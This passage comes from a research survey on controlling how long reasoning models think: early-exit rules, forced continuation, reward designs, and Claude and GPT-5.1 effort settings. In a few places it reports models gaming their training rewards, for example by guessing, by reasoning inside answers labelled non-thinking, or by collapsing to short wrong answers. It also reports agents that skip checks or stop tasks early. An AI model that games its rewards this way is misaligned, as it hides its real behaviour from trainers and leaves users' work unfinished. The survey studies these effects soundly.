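| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5 | 51.7 | 43.2 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 32 | 26 |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.8 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 64 | 40 |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 22 | 4 |
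| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 45 | 14 |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 44 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 57 | 25 |

DEER shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning chain by 44% with no loss of accuracy, but the model's answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, which reduced the total saving to 9%. The rate of second markers also understates the problem. Qwen3-14B rarely wrote a second marker after DynaSoR stopped it, yet its answers more than doubled in length, so some of the reasoning may have moved into the answer without one.

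R1-Distill-14B never produced a second marker on MATH-500 when it had ended its own chain. When DEER inserted the marker, the model rarely produced a second one if the rule had removed less than a fifth of the chain, but did so about 40% of the time if it had removed more than nine-tenths. The resumed text was also longer when the rule had cut more, and nearly all the uses of "Wait" were in that text. The model seems to be finishing the reasoning that the rule interrupted.

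Koh and colleagues suspected that the model pays too little attention to a marker it didn't generate. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the computation for the next one. They tested this by adding a constant to the marker's attention score before the network turns the scores into weights. Adding 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to every other token by e⁴, or about 55. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, this cut the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. The same boost to the marker that opens the chain, or to a token ten places before the end marker, produced no clear reduction.

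Weak attention is therefore one cause, though probably not the only one. In QwQ-32B, the boost lowered the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model also wrote an extra end marker in 60% of cases when it skipped the chain, which suggests a habit from training. Simpler remedies worked about as well on R1-Distill-14B. Inserting the marker twice lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding a short phrase to announce the answer lowered it to 0.1%. Most of the studies that force answers add a similar phrase, so resumed reasoning probably affects them less.

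The resumed reasoning was often useful. Koh and colleagues found that the attention boost lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 chains in which R1-Distill-14B had resumed after DEER stopped it. DEER had stopped many of these chains too soon, and the model had made up for this by continuing to reason after the instruction to stop. Part of the accuracy reported for an early-exit rule may therefore depend on reasoning that the rule was supposed to remove.

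### What a wrong exit costs

The large savings and the poor replay results come from different kinds of question, so they do not conflict. DeepSeek-R1 can recall the answers to many MMLU-Redux questions before it writes anything, so most of its chain is dispensable. A small model working through a competition problem has no answer to recall, and a rule that stops it halfway removes steps it needs. In both cases, stopping early mainly saves computation. It can improve accuracy only slightly, because models seldom lose a correct mathematical answer by continuing.

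A wrong exit is a premature commitment by the program if continuing was worth its cost. The replay figures allow a rough check. Stopping the 1.5-billion-parameter model after two matching answers saved about 118,000 tokens per 100 problems and produced about 12 more wrong answers, or one for every 10,000 tokens saved. At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million tokens, stopping early is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than 10 cents. With Qwen3-14B, DEER saved about 280,000 tokens for each additional wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 2.80 dollars. The DEER figure is much less certain because it rests on a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy.

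In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) set a limit on the share of questions that the full chain answers correctly and early exit does not. They test rules on sample questions from the work the model will do, then pick the rule that uses the fewest tokens while staying within the limit. With a limit of 5%, a learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than a fixed token limit on mathematics with Qwen3 models, and accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of the full chains. But in 8 of 15 settings, which kind of rule used fewer tokens changed when they changed the permitted share.

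### Making the model continue

If a model tries to stop reasoning too soon, the program running it can make it continue. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can impose both a maximum and a minimum length on the reasoning. At the maximum, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. If the model tries to stop before the minimum, the program discards the marker, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue, several times if necessary. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

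They tested the method on s1-32B, a model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The word itself may matter a little, since suppressing the marker twice and adding nothing lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.0% to 90.2%, while adding "Wait" twice left it unchanged. The gains levelled off by the sixth repetition, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

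Later results are mostly discouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most or all of s1's apparent improvement with longer thinking came from capping its length. A model does badly when cut off very early and better as the limit approaches the length it would have chosen anyway, which doesn't show that thinking past that length helps. When the researchers repeated "Wait", accuracy rose at the fourth repetition and fell at the fifth. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced restarts lengthened the average reasoning chain from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 while accuracy steadily declined.

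The effect also depends on the model's training. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), one version of a 7-billion-parameter model could be forced to continue up to six times without getting worse, but got worse at eight. Another version got worse throughout. Muennighoff and colleagues had wondered whether models trained by reinforcement learning would benefit more. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a negative example, a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. It used more tokens after "Wait" but did not regain the ability to improve by thinking longer.

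Adding "Wait" on every question can help on one test and hurt on another, even if the model responds to it in the same way. Suppose the model then corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right ones to wrong. On a test where it was right 60% of the time, it corrects 4 answers in 100 and spoils 3, a gain of one point. On a test where it was right 80% of the time, it corrects 2 and spoils 4, a loss of two points.

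Doubt doesn't always do harm, however. At 96 points where the model had a correct answer, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* inserted a sentence saying that an earlier step was mistaken and that the answer was wrong. The model finished with the right answer 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without the sentence. It still had its earlier work to check against, as it did after the false hints described earlier. "Wait" is probably least useful when the earlier work rests on a misreading, because the word doesn't indicate what to re-examine.

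### Work without a checkable answer

Most of these tests use mathematics or multiple-choice questions, which have short answers that software can compare. The rules are harder to apply to programming. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first 20 tokens of a trial program were usually import statements and function declarations, so a model's confidence in them was weak evidence that it had solved the problem. They extended the trial to 100 tokens, and left agreement rules out of the coding comparison because every trial would have required a complete program.

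A report, a design or a long task for an agent may have no single answer for the model to settle on. Scalena and colleagues warn that the commitment boundary may take a different form in such work or not exist. Stopping once the model reaches the right conclusion may also leave too little support for it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model judge whether the shortened chains justified their answers, and found that some correct answers were less well justified. Weaker justification hardly matters for a multiple-choice score, but a proof with a missing step is incomplete even if its conclusion is true.

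Comparing early exit with the model's own full chain also can't reveal that the full chain was itself closed to alternatives. In Jo's car-wash runs, a rule that skipped Qwen3-8B's thinking would have saved most of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about five points. That rule would be fairly good by the standard of these tests, even though nearly all the answers would have been wrong.

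## Training experiments: how early commitment is learned and how it can be reduced

An outside rule can only cut or extend the reasoning that a model already produces. Training can change what the model thinks about and when it stops. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem and turns each attempt's reward into an advantage:

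advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

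### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, asked whether reasoning chains that commit early to an answer also contain bad reasoning. They use "premature confidence" to mean early commitment, whether or not more thought would have improved the answer. They cut each chain at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer several times at each point, and recorded the share of answers that matched its final answer. For the resulting confidence trajectory, they calculated Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 if confidence rises at every step and near 0 if it has no trend. They classed chains with ρ below 0.4 as prematurely confident and the rest as progressively confident.

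This is a rough way to sort chains, because ρ depends on the order of the values, not their level. A trajectory that climbs steadily from 0.90 to 1.00 has a ρ of 1, although the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began. A perfectly flat trajectory, the clearest case of early commitment, has no defined ρ.

The chains came from two 32-billion-parameter models. Gai and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to split each chain into single statements and check each statement against the question and the earlier statements. The table gives the average number of flaws per chain.

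| Questions | Premature confidence | Progressive confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (long stories and puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning is strong only for common-sense questions. On MuSR, prematurely confident chains have flaws less often than the others at some other thresholds for ρ. Wrong answers don't fully explain the link, since it remains among chains with right answers. With a threshold of 0.5, 12.5% of the right but prematurely confident CSQA chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other right chains. The gap is largest at this threshold, though, and at 0.45 the figures are 7.4% and 5.0%.

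The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One model, asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, wrote that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, then answered "go to jail". Gai and colleagues use a less convincing example to tie this flaw to early confidence. Asked which idea a man called James would not like, the model wrote that he would probably favour option D, then answered A. Its forced answers had agreed on A at least 92% of the time from the start. Gai and colleagues present the final answer as contradicting the reasoning, but ruling out an idea that James likes is a sensible way to answer the question. Some of the flaws in the table may therefore be the auditor's mistakes.

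### How outcome rewards can teach it

Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown to see how early confidence arises. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player given 467, 55 and 524 can reach a target of 936 with (467 + 524) − 55. The reward depended only on whether the final expression was right.

At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning altogether. For example, given 261, 278, 194 and 229 and a target of 406, it wrote only 261 + 278 − 229 + 194, which equals 504. When the researchers told one such version to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, with 169 flaws in its reasoning. A version that had kept its long chains solved 98, with 2 flaws. This comparison may exaggerate the damage, because the first version was told to do something that training had removed. In another test of 100 problems, where the model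 wrote long chains, 31 of the 83 prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 2 of the other 17.

Training on hard problems produces guessing, even though guesses rarely succeed. Gai and colleagues explain this with two factors. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it settles on an answer at once. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning early in training. Accessibility matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

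Suppose a model solves a hard problem 40% of the time when it actually reasons and 5% of the time when it guesses, but it reasons in only one attempt in 200. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success through reasoning is 1.6%, and the chance of at least one lucky guess is about 33%. Nearly all the reward therefore goes to guesses, although reasoning is eight times as likely to succeed.

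Gai and colleagues tested this on four versions of Countdown. Of the two with similar utility, the one with better accessibility ended up with less early confidence. Of the other two, which had similar accessibility, the one with higher utility ended up with less early confidence. The results fit the explanation, but the evidence for each factor comes from a single pair of tasks. As problems get harder, accessibility keeps falling, while utility rises at first and then shrinks, because the model fails the hardest problems either way.

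In untrained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of prematurely confident chains on chemistry questions also rose with model size, even among chains that reached the right answer. This need not be a fault, since larger models can recall more of the answers.

### Rewarding confidence that grows

The remedy, progressive confidence shaping, adds a term to GRPO. The program cuts each attempt at six points, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, and forces answers at each. The six values c now measure how often the forced answer matches the *correct* answer. Each has a fixed weight:

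score = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

The program multiplies the score by a coefficient η and subtracts the result from the advantage, so a negative score increases the advantage. For a trajectory of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the score is 0 + 0.03 + 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.77.

| Trajectory | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | right throughout | 0 |
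| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | wrong throughout | 0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | gradual rise | −0.77 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | sudden jump halfway | −0.90 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | right, then a detour, then right again | −0.32 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | right, then lost | +0.90 |

The bonus is largest when confidence jumps suddenly in the middle rather than rising gradually. This may be appropriate, since Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumps at a single sentence.

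A bigger concern is how the reward treats a model that knows the correct answer immediately. Its flat trajectory scores 0, so it isn't penalized directly, but it misses the bonus that other attempts can earn. The first checkpoint comes before any reasoning, so its true value is the same for every attempt at a given problem. If that value is already 1, a correct attempt can earn a bonus only if its early reasoning temporarily moves the forced answer away from the correct one, as in the fifth row. The reward therefore encourages detours through wrong answers on questions the model can recall. It also has no term for token count, so it doesn't discourage long detours. Applying the bonus only where the model's immediate answer is usually wrong would avoid this.

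The results show no such harm so far, but none of the tests mainly measures recall. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

| Task | Model | Ordinary GRPO (%) | With the new term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| SciQA (science) | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 77.5 |
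| DAPO, hard problems (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2 | 35.1 |

On hard Countdown, the share of chains with a flaw also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the 42-point accuracy gain comes from partial credit, because the term gives a failed attempt a bonus if its reasoning approached the correct answer along the way. When Gai and colleagues applied the term only to correct attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points. This is the best evidence that early commitment under ordinary training was premature in the full sense, since discouraging it led the same model to answers it had been missing.

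The gain is probably so large partly because the baseline was bad. Ordinary GRPO solved 19.1% of the hard problems in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128 attempts, so the model must have given nearly the same answers every time. With the new term, it solved 81.2% in 128 attempts. An appendix also lists the baseline as about 30% rather than 19.1%. η was only 0.01 on this task, so the bonus for the gradual trajectory was less than 0.01, while ordinary advantages were around 1. When all eight attempts fail, the bonus is the only signal, so even a tiny one can matter, but that can't explain the 24-point gain from correct attempts alone. The new term may have prevented a collapse that ordinary GRPO would have avoided with another random seed. Several runs of each method would settle this.

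The other gains, of 2 to 6 points, are more typical. The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most on SciQA, but its baseline was lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's. With 64 attempts per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2025 and from 10.0% to 16.7% on another 30-problem competition, HMMT. Each gain amounts to two more problems solved. The researchers had also used HMMT to choose which saved version of the model to test.

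### Charging for length

Most attempts to train models to think less penalize them for the tokens they use. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a right answer receives a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one receives zero. A simpler version penalizes length in every attempt, right or wrong, which can reward guessing if the penalty is too large.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.005 per token, so a 200-token response cancelled the reward for a right answer. Within 50 training steps, the average response to school arithmetic problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the formula gave too little weight to right answers relative to response length.

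A moderate length penalty can also go wrong, for a different reason. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty of 0.3 × length / 8,192. The model's results on MATH-500, and the reward calculated from them, were as follows.

| Training steps | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 5,553 | 0.685 |
| 400 | 86.8 | 3,279 | 0.748 |
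| 1,200 | 68.0 | 561 | 0.659 |

After 400 steps the model had reached a reasonable compromise, but further training led to a worse result, even as measured by the reward. By the end, accuracy on AIME 2025 had fallen from 30% to zero.

Lee, Lee and colleagues trace this to the division by the standard deviation. Suppose both attempts in a group of two are wrong, and one takes 1,000 tokens and the other 1,010. Their rewards differ by less than 0.0004, but dividing by the similarly small standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for one right and one wrong answer. On problems the model can't solve, GRPO therefore trains it strongly to produce shorter wrong attempts. Reducing the length penalty doesn't help, because its size cancels out in the division.

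All eight configurations with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without it. But the formula printed for some of those eight has the opposite sign, which would reward wrong answers for being *longer*. Either the formula is a misprint or the explanation doesn't fit those runs. One of the two runs that penalized length only on right answers also fell, to 59.6%. The same division applies when every attempt is right and only the lengths differ, which must happen often with a model that solves most of its training problems.

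The proposed remedy, ACOER, gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. It compares each answer's length with a running average for recent correct answers, and cuts the bonus whenever accuracy drops by two points or more. On MATH-500, the model used 62% fewer tokens, while accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The loss was larger on the hardest of the five levels, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The model learned to use more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, but apparently still too few on the hard ones.

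*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by reducing the penalty on correct answers to hard problems. It multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on the problem, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves in 2 of 16 attempts receives an eighth of the full penalty.

Rewarding a model for shorter or longer answers can have side effects. *To Think or Not to Think* found that rewarding short answers sometimes made answers longer, and that rewarding long ones eventually led the model to repeat itself. According to *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), accuracy peaks at an intermediate length whichever method is used to control length. As outputs get longer, the model's most frequent answer is right on more problems, but individual attempts differ from that answer more often.

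### Giving credit to parts of a chain

Ordinary GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If a model reaches the right answer, then reconsiders and ends with a wrong one, training discourages the good reasoning along with the mistake. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) introduce DASH, which uses the answers a model states along the way to separate the good reasoning from the bad.

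Suppose the correct answer is 18, and the model states 12, then 18, then 18 again, and finally 20. DASH divides the chain at these four points:

- The text before 12 gets a weak positive advantage, because the chain did find the right answer at some point.
- The text from 12 to the first 18 gets a full positive advantage.
- The text that confirms 18 gets a smaller one, so that the model doesn't learn to confirm an answer endlessly.
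- The text from 18 to 20 gets a negative advantage, which grows to as much as three times its starting size.

DASH raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48% with GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% with a variant called DR-GRPO. DR-GRPO without DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, at 50.3% compared with 47.5% for DASH, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that DASH was best. Removing any one of four components from the GRPO version of DASH left the average below that of plain GRPO, so either all four are necessary or the half-point gain is within the noise. The 4.1-point gain on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a larger model, is better evidence that DASH improves accuracy.

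The trained model's responses contained 41% fewer explicit changes of approach than those produced after DR-GRPO training, but were the same length. Training with a simple bonus for short correct answers lowered the AIME 2024 score from the untrained model's 60.5% to 58.5%, and Lee, Dai and colleagues found that it weakened the model's ability to recover from a wrong answer. DASH mainly addresses harmful overthinking. It can encourage a model to abandon a wrong answer, but only if at least one attempt goes on to state the right one.

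### Learning from the model's most probable chains

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models can already detect when they have reasoned enough, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. They searched for reasoning chains with a high average log-probability across all tokens, rather than picking each token by its own probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and reduced its thinking tokens from 3,126 to 2,213, compared with ordinary sampling. In the chains that the search kept, the marker that ends the reasoning was the top-ranked choice when it appeared. When chains were kept based only on the probability of the next token, they ended too soon and accuracy fell to 79%.

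The result shows that the model assigns high probability to some short, correct chains. It does not by itself show that the model can detect when to stop, because the search compares several chains, whereas a model in ordinary use produces only one. The 10,000-token limit also favoured whichever method wrote less. And a probable chain can be wrong, as Qwen3-8B's fluent arguments for walking to the car wash were.

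The training method, SAGE-RL, avoids most of these problems because it still rewards only correct answers. Six of the eight attempts at each problem come from ordinary sampling and two from a version of the search called SAGE. SAGE keeps two unfinished chains, samples four possible next steps for each, and retains the two most probable of the eight results. It repeats this until its chains reach the end marker. If these short chains succeed more often than the others, training makes their style more likely.

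| Model | Training | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 83.2 | 4,882 | 20.9 | 11,669 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 83.6 | 3,907 | 24.1 | 8,263 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO with SAGE | 84.8 | 2,915 | 26.5 | 7,479 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 94.4 | 5,640 | 67.3 | 18,342 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 93.6 | 4,470 | 66.6 | 13,981 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO with SAGE | 95.0 | 3,015 | 66.6 | 10,052 |

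The GRPO rows differ in only two of every eight attempts, so the comparison isolates the effect of those two. For the stronger model, the benefit is almost entirely that it uses fewer tokens. SAGE-RL shortens responses without explicitly penalizing length, so it is less likely than a length penalty to teach the model to guess.

### Choosing whether to think at all

A model can also learn to decide, before it starts, whether a question needs any reasoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, add a bonus δ to the reward of every attempt that skips the chain of thought. Training then favours skipping when

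accuracy without thinking + δ > accuracy with thinking

So δ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to avoid thinking. If a question has a 90% chance of a right answer without thinking and 93% with it, a model trained with a δ of 0.05 should skip, and one trained with 0.02 should think. A reasoning model almost never skips of its own accord, so the researchers force half of the attempts in training to do so. These are results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

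| δ | MATH-500 (%) | Skipped (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Skipped (%) | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 80.6 | 0 | 29.4 | 0 | 12,073 |
| 0 | 86.0 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 0.2 | 9,279 |
| 0.05 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 31.0 | 40.4 | 6,679 |
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 26.7 | 83.5 | 5,301 |

With no bonus (δ = 0), the model learned to skip thinking on half of the easier problems and almost none of the hard ones, and it was more accurate than with any larger bonus. Raising δ to 0.1 saved about 4,000 tokens per AIME problem but lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, which is one fewer right answer for every 49,000 tokens saved. At $10 per million tokens, that is worthwhile only if an error costs less than 49 cents.

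Zhang and colleagues chose 0.05 for their main results and report that accuracy rose. But when Huang and colleagues tested the method, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.2% to 80.4%. The token limit may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at about 16,000 tokens, which would hurt the untrained model most because it wrote the longest chains.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, have the model begin each response with one of two special tokens, for a short answer or a long one. A right short answer earns 1, a right long one earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer earns −1. Comparing the expected rewards, skipping pays when

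accuracy without thinking > accuracy with thinking × (1 − γ/2)

The rule therefore allows a proportional loss rather than a fixed one as in AdaptThink. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used thinking on every AIME problem, 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.1% to 81.8%, so some of the problems it answered without thinking needed it.

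The choice of mode is hard to train because it is a single token. Ordinary GRPO gives that token about 1/5,000 of the weight in a 5,000-token response and 1/500 in a 500-token one. Fang and colleagues give it a fixed weight of its own to stop the model from settling on one mode. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes another reason models do this. A mode with even a slight advantage comes up more often, so it receives more reinforcement, until the other modes disappear. The paper's method penalizes unbalanced use of its three modes and adds a forced warm-up and a length cap for each. *When2Think* (2026) keeps both of its modes in use by sampling them equally often during training, much as AdaptThink does.

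A model can also earn the reward for skipping its chain of thought and still reason in its answer, so a count of skipped chains is poor evidence that it thinks less. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) examined AutoThink, another method of this kind, after its first stage of training. On AIME 2024, responses labelled as non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those labelled as thinking. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in their 7-billion-parameter model by searching its answers for words like "Wait". The problem was small there, as these words appeared in 4.2% of non-thinking responses, up from 0.9% before training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that when researchers train a model only in its non-thinking mode, much of the improvement comes from thinking that moves into that mode.

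*Switch-Reasoner* (2026), a method for models that reason about pictures, treats thinking as a tool, which makes the model's choice of whether to think easier to observe. The model either answers directly or calls the tool, and it receives the instruction to reason only after calling it.

### Rewarding progress

A choice made at the outset can't respond to what the model discovers on the way. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trains the decision at points within the chain. It warns that rewarding success in the fewest tokens can lead a model to commit prematurely on problems that need exploration. The method, MRT, divides a chain into blocks at words such as "Wait", and gives each block credit for the change it makes in stop-now accuracy:

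progress of a block = stop-now accuracy after it − stop-now accuracy before it

If accuracy goes from 20% to 50%, then to 40% and finally to 80%, the three blocks receive rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. The total is 0.6, the last value minus the first. A detour that ends at the accuracy it started from adds nothing to the total, so the reward neither encourages nor penalizes padding the chain.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the program cuts off a reasoning chain after a random number of blocks. From that point, the model answers immediately in half of the new attempts and continues reasoning in the other half, and the program compares the rewards. If one of four immediate answers is right and three of four continuations are, the average advantage is −0.5 for stopping and +0.5 for continuing, so the model becomes more likely to continue from that point. Of all these methods, this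 one comes closest to the comparison that defines premature commitment, because it measures the accuracy of both stopping and continuing from the same point.

MRT raised the average accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 55.9%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 55.0%, and a length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. According to the paper, MRT's gain is two to three times that of GRPO (here, 1.4 points versus 0.5), and MRT needs about a third fewer tokens than GRPO for the same accuracy.

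### What each objective counts as enough

These methods embody different ideas of the right amount of thinking.

| Method | What counts as enough | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | any amount that ends in a right answer | cost, and how the model got there |
| Length penalty | stopping when more tokens cost more than they add in accuracy | whether the set price suits the question |
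| Progressive confidence shaping | enough for the answer to become right partway through | cost, and answers the model already knows |
| DASH | reasoning until the model states a right answer | ideas that never reach a stated answer |
| SAGE-RL | the length of the model's most probable successful chains | successful chains the model finds improbable |
| AdaptThink | none, if skipping loses less than δ | how many tokens thinking would take |
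| Thinkless | none, if skipping loses less than a set proportion | how many tokens thinking would take |
| MRT | continuing while it raises accuracy | cost |

Suppose 2,000 tokens of thought would raise accuracy from 90% to 94% on one question and from 2% to 6% on another. The gain and the number of tokens are the same, so the rule from the theory section gives the same decision for both if the stakes are equal. MRT favours thinking on both. AdaptThink with a δ of 0.05 skips thinking on both, and so does the length penalty that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested, which is 0.073 for 2,000 tokens. Thinkless with a γ of 0.1 skips thinking on the first but not the second. It penalises thought only when the answer is right, so thinking carries almost no penalty on problems the model nearly always fails. That protects hard problems from pressure to be brief, but it can also encourage long chains with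 little chance of success.

None of these rewards depends on the stakes, since a right answer earns the same reward on every training problem. To learn to think longer when an error would be more serious, a model would need training requests that vary in how serious an error would be, and rewards that reflect the difference.

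## Observations of products that decide how long to think

Users know that some errors would be worse for them than others. Most products let them express this through an effort setting, and the company picks a default for those who don't change it. In spring 2026, one such default was part of a public dispute over whether a coding tool was no longer thinking enough.

### What an effort setting controls

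Anthropic's Claude models use adaptive thinking. For each request, the model judges whether reasoning would improve the answer, then writes a chain of thought or skips it. Most current models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, extra high and max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, effort is soft guidance, and no level guarantees thinking on every request. When the model works through a series of tool calls, the first request after a user's message usually gets most of the reasoning, and later requests may get none, even at max. The model also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows.

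Skipping thought is sometimes sensible, because reading the output of a routine command may take none. But during the last requests of a long task, the model also decides whether the work is finished, and skipping thought there could leave the task incomplete. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* describes thinking as "always on" for some models, including Claude Opus 5.5. This means that nobody can switch the mode off, though the model may still skip thinking on some requests.

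*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the model receives the effort level along with the prompt and learned in training how to behave at each level. The effort level sets how thorough and certain the model must be before it treats a task as done, so it affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks.

Hallie also suggests choosing a more capable model when the current one had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got it wrong. If it skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway, Hallie suggests raising the effort instead. This advice applies the distinction between lacking the ability and stopping too soon. It can mislead when a model thinks at length about the wrong things, as Qwen3-8B did in the car-wash runs, because such a model appears to have tried.

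Anthropic's *Effort* warns that at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a search or check when it has a long agent prompt. It also warns that max effort can make Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks.

Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. A developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level drops from high to medium. The new model does not necessarily think less, because the same label can mean different things in different models. For example, Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test them again.

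The service stores the processed text of a conversation to reuse in the next request, but changing the effort level for one difficult question can make that stored copy unusable. In Anthropic's demonstration, switching from medium to low forced the service to reprocess 3,546 stored tokens. A newer way of changing effort for a single message avoids this on some models. Without it, users have a reason to keep one level for a whole conversation, even if the difficulty and stakes vary from message to message.

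### GPT-5.1 spreads its thinking more widely

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described a similar shift in November 2025. It reported that, in a representative sample of ChatGPT tasks, GPT-5.1 Thinking was about twice as fast as GPT-5 Thinking on the fastest tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes OpenAI's chart with the following figures.

| Percentile of tasks | Change in tokens from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 |
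|---|---|
| 10th | −57% |
| 30th | −31% |
| 50th | 0% |
| 70th | +21% |
| 90th | +71% |

The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th grew about fourfold (1.71 / 0.43). This change does not necessarily reduce total token use. Suppose GPT-5 had used 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens at these five percentiles. GPT-5.1 would then use 43, 207, 1,000, 3,630 and 17,100. The total would rise by 53%, even though the middle value stayed the same.

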